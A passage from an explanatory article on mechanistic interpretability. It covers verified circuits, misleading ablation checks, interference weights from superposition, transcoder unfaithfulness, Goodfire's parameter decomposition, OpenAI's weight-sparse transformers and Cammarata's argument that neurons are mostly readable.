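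Their explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Computing the bound took about a third as long as trying every input. Many of the networks with a bound of 0% didn't fit the explanation. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Ablation-style experiments hadn't revealed its weakness. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that couldn't work by cosets, the results still seemed to support the coset explanation. They caution that a low bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may have been looser than necessary.

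*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to the MLP layer of networks that do modular addition. Earlier work had checked explanations of this layer only by trying every input. The paper explains the layer as a form of numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up many small pieces.

Guarantees for larger models are narrower. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* reports a verified circuit for closing quotations in a model the size of GPT-2. The circuit has only three connections, and the guarantee covers 1,280 specified prompts. But the circuit includes an attention program that the researcher installed, so the proof applies to a modified model. For the nearly identical task of choosing a closing bracket, only a circuit with all 144 attention heads was exact.

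Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to GPT-2 one layer at a time. The verifiers bounded how far readable substitutes for parts of the model can differ from the originals when input words are replaced with synonyms. The substitutes became less accurate in later layers. The verifiers can't yet follow a range of inputs through the whole model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still describes work on proofs and certified circuits as limited to small models.

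### How checks mislead

Ablation can make an important part look useless if another part takes over. Suppose the quotation model had a backup head in a later layer that adds +2 or −2 for the correct mark, but only when the opener head's output is unusual. Replacing the opener head's output with its average, +4, would activate the backup, and the model would still answer correctly. Removing only the backup would change nothing. To detect the opener head's role, the researcher would have to remove both heads together, or hold the backup at its normal output while removing the opener head.

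*Towards Verifiable Transformers* replaced attention heads in a model of about 8,000 parameters with symbolic programs, then retrained the model. It recovered its original behaviour almost exactly, but it bypassed the programs to do so. A training objective that made the replaced heads individually important moved the mechanism to a later head.

Several circuits can also pass the same test. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines six parts by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of the parts are 1. The parts compute

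x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and x₂ XOR x₂

and the output is always x₂. The first part alone is a faithful circuit, since it copies x₂. But an x₁ part together with an x₁ XOR x₂ part is also faithful, and neither of these can do the job alone. One circuit copies the answer and the other reconstructs it, and both match the network on every input.

The example also shows that removing parts one at a time can fail to reveal superfluous ones. In the circuit made of the first three parts, removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing both x₁ parts together does not. Some published circuits also contain superfluous parts. For two of those examined in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

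Reading weights or attention patterns can also mislead. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer transformers trained on correctly nested brackets of several types. The trained models were at least 97% accurate, but their attention usually didn't focus on the last bracket still open, even though that bracket determines which closing bracket may come next.

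A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may follow, so inserting any number of pairs into a text doesn't change the correct prediction. For the model to be correct on texts of any length, the effects of the two brackets in a pair must therefore cancel out in its second layer. Wen and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the first layer, this condition is necessary and, for a suitable construction, also sufficient. Many attention patterns meet it, including one that attends equally to everything and so gives no information about brackets. The bracket program extracted by Huang and colleagues is a simpler case because its attention only averages the tokens. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that inspect single parts of a model, but they don't think their criticism contradicts work on whole circuits.

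### AlgZoo and full understanding

Gross and colleagues suggested that estimating what typically happens might avoid the errors that worst-case proofs accumulate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety organisation that funded their work, takes this approach. ARC offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a test for anyone trying to understand models completely.

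For ARC, explaining a model means estimating its performance by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on examples. An estimate can be judged by comparing its error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Surprise accounting is a stricter measure that counts, in bits, the coincidences in the model that remain unexplained, including any that the explanation itself relies on. The model is fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

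ARC has worked longest on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

In the smallest network, the difference between the two logits is a linear function of the inputs within each of a few regions. In most regions, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two regions, the network compares the numbers using coefficients that are equal to within about one part in 2,048. This small mismatch implies an error rate of about one in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, which plausibly matches the optimisation involved.

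Checking regions one by one is infeasible for the 432-parameter network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC found that several of the network's 16 neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one input left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but it needs 22 neurons, most of which have no known counterpart in the trained network. Eleven of the trained neurons are mostly too densely connected to read in this way. Readers who took up the challenge have fitted simple formulas to some of the activity, but they have not derived the accuracy from the weights.

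ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match random sampling on this network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes estimates of this type that beat sampling for networks with random weights. It identifies trained networks as a key challenge and suggests that estimating their expected outputs will probably require access to the course of training as well as the final weights.

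### A checklist for claims of reverse engineering

- Is the result a weight table, a circuit or a program, and which inputs does it cover?
- Does it describe the original model, or one that the researchers simplified, retrained or rebuilt?
- What replaced the parts they removed: zeros, averages, values from other texts, or the worst values they could find?
- Did they remove possible backups together, and groups of parts as well as single ones?
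- Did they put a rival explanation through the same test, and did it fail?
- How much of the behaviour remains unexplained, and how often does the explanation fail on rare inputs?
- Can the explanation predict something that nobody used to find it, such as the model's accuracy or its errors on new inputs?

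## When MLP layers are included

Most of the models explained so far have no MLP layers, or have one that computes a single simple function, like the one in the bracket program. In a standard language model, MLP layers contain about two thirds of the parameters, and path expansion stops at each one.

### Why the expansion stops

Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(input − 1), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the tokens "not" and "only" each add 0.6 to its input. The neuron outputs 0 when either token appears alone and 0.2 when both appear. Because the output depends on the combination, no table of single-token effects can describe what the neuron does to the logits.

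Freezing helps less with MLP layers than with attention. If an analyst holds fixed which neurons are active on a text, the layer becomes linear for that text. But an attention head's QK table also shows how its attention would change on another text, one pair of tokens at a time. Neurons have no such table, because each responds to the sum of everything in its input, and a layer of 1,024 neurons has up to 2^1024 combinations of active and inactive neurons.

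The alternative is to stop at the neurons and treat each one as a variable in the program, as the Distill researchers did with InceptionV1. This works only if each neuron has a meaning. Elhage and colleagues had reasons to expect this, since the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage one feature per neuron, and there are four times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream. But they struggled to form hypotheses about neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through a model, which often respond to short phrases with similar meanings. Many others seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers still disagree about how unreadable neurons are, but they have usually attributed the difficulty to superposition.

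### Weights in superposition

Superposition also affects the connections between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrate this with a small network that compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

The virtual weights from input features to output features are the entries of WᵀW. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with weight 1 and to every other feature with weight 0.

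Now take five features and two dimensions. Under some conditions, trained networks place the features at the angles of a regular pentagon. If the five vectors have length 1, the virtual weights are the cosines of the angles between them:

| | To itself | To each of its two neighbours | To each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual weight | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

Twenty of the 25 weights differ from the ideal, and training can't make them all zero because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. A bias of −0.31 makes them harmless as long as only one feature is active at a time. If feature 1 has the value 1, the network outputs 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tradeoff, in which a nonlinear readout suppresses small interference but also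 shrinks the true values. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, each receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is negative, so the network outputs 0 for both. Feature 2 is absent but receives 0.31 from each of them, so its output after the bias is 0.31. This arrangement is therefore useful only when features seldom occur together.

When two layers both hold features in superposition, the errors multiply. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) gives the rule. If the model needs a weight w from feature i to feature j, storing it also creates a weight from any feature k to any feature l of

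w × (overlap of i and k) × (overlap of j and l)

A useful weight of 5, with overlaps of 0.3 and 0.4, creates a stray weight of 5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6 between two features that may be unrelated. Every useful weight creates stray weights like this, and between some pairs of features they add up to a large weight. So a researcher who had found every feature correctly would still see connections that serve no purpose.

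Stray weights are easier to separate from useful ones when they are small, as they mostly are in the simplest toy networks. But Olah and colleagues also trained a network to imitate a more complicated set of connections among 128 features, using only 16 dimensions. In that network, the useful and stray weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

One can define an interference weight by comparing the network with an ideal one that has room for every feature. Nobody knows the ideal weights for a trained language model, so it is more practical to define an interference weight as one whose deletion leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learned a ranking of all the virtual weights between 128 features in a toy network, and setting the low-ranked ones to zero lowered the network's loss.

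Overlap between features can also help the network. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange features that tend to occur together so that interference from each one strengthens the others. This is one reason to judge a weight by its effect on the loss rather than by whether an ideal network would have it.

### Transcoders

To calculate virtual weights through an MLP layer, researchers first need units with clearer meanings than neurons. A transcoder supplies them. It is a second network trained to imitate an MLP layer with many features, of which few are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the form

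z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the input to the MLP layer and z lists how active each feature is. A feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines when it is active. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what it then adds to the residual stream. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z

The squared error keeps the output close to the original layer's, and the penalty on z keeps most features at zero.

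A transcoder is itself an MLP layer, only wider, so path expansion stops at its features just as it stops at neurons. Its advantage is that people can often say what the features represent. In a blind test by Dunefsky, raters looked at 50 random features from a transcoder for one layer of Pythia-410M, mixed with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that splits activations into features without modelling what a layer computes. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable and 38 of the autoencoder's.

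The effect of one feature on another in a later layer, at the same token position, is also simple:

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The dot product is a virtual weight, the same for every text. With sparse autoencoders, the route from a feature before an MLP layer to one after it runs through all the neurons, so researchers can measure the connection only on particular inputs. They might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence without learning whether English surnames would also activate it. With a transcoder, they can check this from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. The highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all surname endings, so they could tell what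 the feature was for before seeing it in any text.

### The same outputs by a different mechanism

All this describes the transcoder, and it describes the original model only if the two compute their outputs in the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which they don't. The original layer takes the absolute value of each input, which needs two ReLU neurons per input:

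|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this solution. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this input and produces the whole answer at once. The original layer has no such feature. Using this one feature instead of the three that the first solution needs for that input lowers the sparsity penalty. The feature doesn't form if either the repetition or the penalty is removed.

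The two mechanisms agree on the repeated input but respond differently when that input changes. Suppose the feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). If x₃ falls from 1 to 0.5, the original layer's first output stays at 1, while the feature's contribution to that output falls to 0.5. Someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first output depends on the third input.

Olah proposes penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy problem, this penalty removed the memorised feature. He doesn't think a transcoder for a real model should match the original layer's Jacobian perfectly, because superposition blurs that Jacobian too. He also points out that a transcoder can differ from the original only so much, since it replaces one layer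 at a time and has to reproduce that layer's output.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to every later layer as well as their own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, with the XORs in one layer and the AND in the next. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly but used no features in the second layer, because it had turned the two steps into a look-up table in the first. Each active feature in a later layer adds to the penalty, while an extra connection from a feature that is already active adds almost nothing. There are signs of the same tendency in GPT-2 Small, where the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Transcoders whose features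 write only to their own layer showed no such imbalance, although the researchers trained them in otherwise the same way, with all layers together. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2.

More direct measurements on language models are discouraging. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied 13 published transcoders for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of a transcoder and the original layer had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means they agree perfectly in direction. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron, and the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. Most features also depended on the random starting point of training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a million-feature transcoder twice, only about 22,000 features had a close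 match in the other run.

A Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes to the input, and Olah's point about blurring means that 1 isn't the right target. Still, 0.3 is low enough that a connection between two transcoder features shouldn't count as a fact about the original model until someone has tested it in that model.

### A tiny model in 331 million weights

Turner, Wu and Batson combined these pieces in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the source of the ACETYLCHOLINE example. They trained a transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. It has one layer, four heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The model has no biases or layer normalisation, so every path is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out the matrices along each path.

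| Connection | Product | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token to logit | W_U W_E | 21.0 million |
| Current token to feature | W_enc W_E | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | W_U W_dec | 16.8 million |
| Attended token to logit (four heads) | W_U W_OV W_E | 83.9 million |
| Attended token to feature (four heads) | W_enc W_OV W_E | 83.9 million |
| Attention scores (four heads) | W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | 104.9 million |

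Here W_E has a column for each of the 4,096 tokens and each of the 1,024 positions. The total is 331 million weights, over 100 times the number of parameters. The expanded model gives exactly the original's outputs because the researchers add back the transcoder's error, a correction they don't attribute to any weight.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, measured as an estimate of the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it. For a weight w that leads to a single logit, the estimate is the average over the training text of

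½ w² s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. The last factor matters most. With w and s both equal to 1, the effect is 0.125 nats if p is one half and 0.00005 nats if p is one in 10,000. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its target is never plausible when its source is active.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a weight is removed. Unlike effectiveness, it shows whether the weight's effect is good. In the earlier example of a weight of 1 to a token with probability one half, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 nats when that token is correct and lowers it by 0.38 nats when another token is correct. The weight is therefore helpful overall if its target is correct more than 38% of the time.

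The weight from "IN" to "utions", the largest from that token to any logit, is harmful, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that it is an interference weight, because there would have been no reason to make it large if training could have set each virtual weight separately. The example is persuasive partly because this path runs straight from tokens to logits, which both have known meanings, so the weight can't be an artifact of an imperfect transcoder. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a feature that responds to the word "all" has its strongest token connections to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente".

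Large weights aren't always misleading. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are among its most helpful. Another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful.

The measurements can also reveal a small circuit that sorting weights by size would hide. One feature responds to line breaks in blocks of code declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but positions barely matter because their direct effect and their effect through attention almost cancel. The weight from the line-break token is small, and the most effective weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention to surrounding code excites the feature at line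 breaks and other whitespace alike, and the negative weights keep it off everywhere except at line breaks.

### What is left after pruning

Across the whole model, the weights with the largest effects are overwhelmingly helpful. In a sample from each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Weights with moderate effects are a mix of helpful and harmful, and a great many weights do almost nothing. Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

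| Weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 4.9 nats lower than that of a uniform guess, and removing 85% of the weights undoes about 1.4% of that improvement. Removing weights in order of size did far worse. But the 50 million weights that remain are still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the original number, made the model much worse.

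A better ranking probably wouldn't change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Tens of percent were helpful by a statistically clear margin, which corresponds to tens of millions of weights in the whole model. Most of these help very little. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate that 2.4% of the weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, while reaching 99% takes 13.6%, about 45 million. The lower figure is more hopeful, but it comes from adding up the effects of single weights. They didn't build a model with only those weights, and removing many weights together can have effects that don't appear when each is removed alone.

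### Is the basis at fault?

The pruned model is still a weight table that nobody could read as a program. Turner, Wu and Batson attribute this to the basis, the set of units between which they calculated the weights. The same computation can need many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose a model has learned that any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. This takes a million weights between individual tokens, all of them helpful, but only one between the two groups. The researchers also suspect that some of their transcoder features and all four attention heads each combine several functions.

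This view has some support, because all 331 million weights come from 2.9 million parameters. The tens of millions of helpful weights therefore can't be that many independent facts, and the table must contain a lot of repetition. But the original parameters are the only shorter description anyone has, and they are unreadable. Turner, Wu and Batson didn't test another basis. Much of what a language model learns may be particular associations between words, and in that case even the best basis would leave a long list.

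The experiment is also relevant to the disagreement between Shlegeris and Olah over whether weights can be understood without data. The expansion uses only weights, but telling "utions" from "E" required running the model on hundreds of millions of tokens. An explanation pruned in this way depends on the training text, and a weight that was ineffective in training may start to matter on unusual input. Some researchers suspect that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think it likely that people checking a model's safety can mostly ignore these weights, but say they aren't fully convinced.

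Larger models also have too many possible connections to test each one by deletion. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, and by 2025 Anthropic was training cross-layer transcoders with tens of millions of features, which makes at least 10^14 pairs. Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs, which trace influences on one prompt at a time, largely to avoid interference weights.

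## Choosing other parts to read

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer using readable units, but it is a separate network and may compute the same outputs differently. Since 2025, researchers have tried to avoid using a substitute network. A team at the AI startup Goodfire split a model's own weights into simpler parts, and a team at OpenAI trained new models in which nearly all weights are zero. Other researchers, at Goodfire and in an Anthropic fellowship programme, returned to studying single neurons and concluded that the field had abandoned them too early.

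### Splitting the weights

The entries of a weight matrix are seldom its natural parts. Take the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). It is the sum of two simpler matrices:

- Part A measures how far the input points along (1, 1) and writes the result to the first output.
- Part B measures how far the input points along (1, −1) and writes the result to the second output.

For the input (1, 1), part A outputs (2, 0) and part B outputs (0, 0). This multiplication uses all four entries of the original matrix, but deleting part B would not change this result. Matrices like A and B have rank one, so each reads a single direction v and writes a single direction u. Given an input x, it outputs u (v · x).

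Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which the Goodfire team introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026, looks for rank-one parts of this type in every weight matrix of a trained model:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Δ is whatever the parts don't cover, and training keeps it small. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can also separate computations on features in superposition.

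A helper network assigns each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. Training pushes these values down so that each input needs as few parts as possible. If g is 0, removing some or all of the part at that position should leave the model's predictions unchanged. To enforce this, the method multiplies each part by a number m between g and 1, runs the model with the altered weights and measures the KL divergence from the original predictions. A part with importance 1 is therefore never altered.

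The predictions have to hold under every combination of these removals. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3 from it. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant parts together would wrongly discard both. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, so VPD has to count both as important. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses some random ones and some that an adversary finds by adjusting the numbers m to damage the predictions as much as possible. The adversary helps shape the explanation during training, whereas Hadad and colleagues used verification to test and select circuits in a finished model.

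This requirement also discourages the kind of memorising that Olah demonstrated in a transcoder. If 100 narrow parts did the same job, each in a different context, only one would be necessary on any input. But the test can leave the other 99 switched on, which would make the output far too large.

The team's previous method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, already used rank-one parts, because a part that spans all the weights takes up as much memory as the model. It tested only random removals. Researchers had applied it to toy models and to one layer of GPT-2 Small. Parameter decomposition had also recovered induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task.

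### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The Goodfire team trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters on part of The Pile, then applied VPD to it. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers but left out the embedding and unembedding. The method had room for 38,912 parts and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of them matter at each token position, and 92 of those are in the last layer.

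The table shows how well the model predicts new text when it runs on the parts alone, without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss (nats) | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts removed at random, wholly or partly | 2.84 | 27% |
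| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important parts lowers the typical probability of the right token by about a fifth. A model that has had 12% of its training has already learned a good deal, but the explanation leaves out whatever it learns in the other 88%. The team compares its figures with the 10% that other researchers recovered after replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. The comparison is loose because late training brings smaller and smaller improvements and the two models differ enormously in size.

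VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same model's MLP layers, given the same number of active parts. This was partly because VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained on the output of each layer. When all the methods had the same objective, VPD was no longer better in every comparison, though it still did better when the test differed from the training. VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as features from ordinary transcoders. To test this, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The language model did about equally well with both methods, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

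VPD's clearest advantage over transcoders is that the number of parts in use hardly changed when the team varied its capacity from half to four times the original. Transcoders split broad features into narrower ones when given a larger dictionary, so their number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. VPD's stability makes it more plausible that its parts reflect the model's own structure rather than the method.

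### Attention spread over several heads

The 2021 framework treats the attention head as the natural unit, but a VPD part can extend over all the heads in a layer. Within each head, the QK circuit becomes a sum over pairs of parts, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

W_QK = Σ v_q (u_q · u_k) v_kᵀ

The dot product u_q · u_k measures how strongly the pair contributes to the attention score in that head. The model's second layer uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, so each head has 720 pairs, compared with almost 590,000 entries in the matrix W_QK. Because the model uses rotary encoding, each pair's strength also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

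One head in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so it would usually be called a previous-token head. VPD attributes the behaviour to one query part and one key part, both active on nearly every token, which reinforce each other at short distances in several heads. Removing this pair's contribution destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention was substantial. The heads seem to fetch mostly different information from the recent tokens, although the evidence for this is weak.

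The same query part also pairs with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the most recent boundary, and some heads attend much further back to reach it than others. A more selective query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mainly when the verb follows "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem", because the earlier word has a matching key part. The matching is crude, since a verb can also match an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

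A mechanism can be spread across several attention heads, each of which may also take part in other mechanisms. Reading such a layer one head at a time means describing the same mechanism repeatedly and mixing it with others. Turner, Wu and Batson suspected this was true of the four heads in their tiny model.

The Goodfire researchers also used their parts to edit the model by hand, rewriting the piece of its algorithm that predicts emoticons, which they present as a proof of concept. Parameter decomposition suits this kind of test because its parts are pieces of the weights, whereas an engineer can't tell from a transcoder feature which weights to change.

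### When the adversary tries harder

The main objection to the decomposition comes from its own test, in which an adversary may alter only the parts that VPD calls unimportant. With 20 steps to improve its choice, the adversary changes the predictions by 0.83 nats of KL divergence. With 80 steps the change is 3.8 nats, and with 160 it is 25, which leaves little of the original predictions. Strictly speaking, then, some combinations of these parts are not safe to remove.

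The Goodfire researchers reply that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, and they have a point. Nearly 9,800 of the parts in use are unimportant at a typical position, but many of them still respond slightly to the input because of superposition. An adversary can keep the parts whose small effects push in the same direction and remove those that would have cancelled them, which never happens when the model runs normally. But it's still unclear how much robustness is enough. Until someone settles that, a small figure at 20 steps rules out gross errors but doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful.

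The other limit is size, as the decomposed model is about half as large as GPT-2 Small. Its important parts still perform well below the full model.

### Training a model to be readable

One can train a model to have few connections from the start instead of searching for simple parts in a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with GPT-2-style transformers trained to predict Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few inputs and outputs, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

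They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel (one entry of a head's query, key or value) or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. They fixed all other nodes at their average values. The circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss on Python code.

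The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive after any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The four main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, 9 of which belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope people could eventually find such circuits without choosing a task first.

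Another circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, and it needs two attention heads. The first copies the variable's name to the position where the program created the set. When the name appears again later, the second head uses the copied name to find that position and retrieves the type. This is K-composition, the same arrangement as in an induction head.

The most convincing result concerns nested lists. The model has to decide whether one or two closing brackets should come next, and its circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than one open bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as flat ones. It did, even with all its nodes restored, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. (The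 bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids this error by comparing the averages with the share of the start marker.)

### What sparsity costs

Sparser weights make a model of a given size less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both lower loss and smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training is also very inefficient because it computes gradients for every weight, including the zeros. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has matrices with 10 billion entries. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

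They propose a way around this but have only preliminary results. They train a sparse model together with an existing dense one and add "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. They train the pair to predict correctly even when a computation starts in one model and continues in the other. If this works at scale, people could learn about the dense model by reading the sparse one. But the sparse model would then be a substitute for the dense one, with the same doubts about faithfulness as a transcoder.

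Drori replicated the work and found that even in a sparse model, a small circuit can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model performs the task. The search procedure allows this because it looks for any set of nodes that performs the task while every other node is frozen at its average. Such a set may exist even if the complete model solves the task another way.

Gao and colleagues had a partial answer to this worry. When they removed only the circuit's nodes from the model, it did much worse on the tasks. That shows the nodes matter, but not that they work together as the diagram indicates. The failure on long lists is better evidence, because they predicted it from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. But it supports only one circuit, and they chose the three tasks they interpreted by hand because the circuits looked simple. Interpreting each circuit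 took a researcher about a day.

### Were neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* questioned whether any of this untangling was necessary. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had worked on the Distill articles that made superposition the standard explanation for confusing neurons. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread their evidence.

The best-known example was the car feature in InceptionV1, which seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. If those neurons did store the car feature, some later neuron should recover it from the combination, but Cammarata says none does. He knows of no other published circuit like it. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now attributes this to a V shape they share.

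He also retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 made sense, but he judged 99 to 100% of those in the retrained network easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single one for many kinds of car, but these did not mix unrelated things. This substantially challenges the vision evidence, though a network with a changed architecture isn't direct evidence of what the original one was doing.

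Cammarata disputes two findings from 2023 about language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

His own estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, because neurons in current models can activate strongly in both directions, and the two may mean different things. About 90% of the poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of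 parameters, including Kimi K3.

These percentages depend on how far down the list of activations one looks. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. It seems to have one job if one considers only the strong activations, but several related jobs if one includes the weak ones. The percentages also depend on the tools used. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", a pattern missed with a tool that showed only the preceding text. For strong activations, Cammarata estimates, based on small samples, that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

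He explains most of the remaining variety by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron looks like a mixture if you examine it only at the end of training, but you can see how the meanings are connected if you follow its development.

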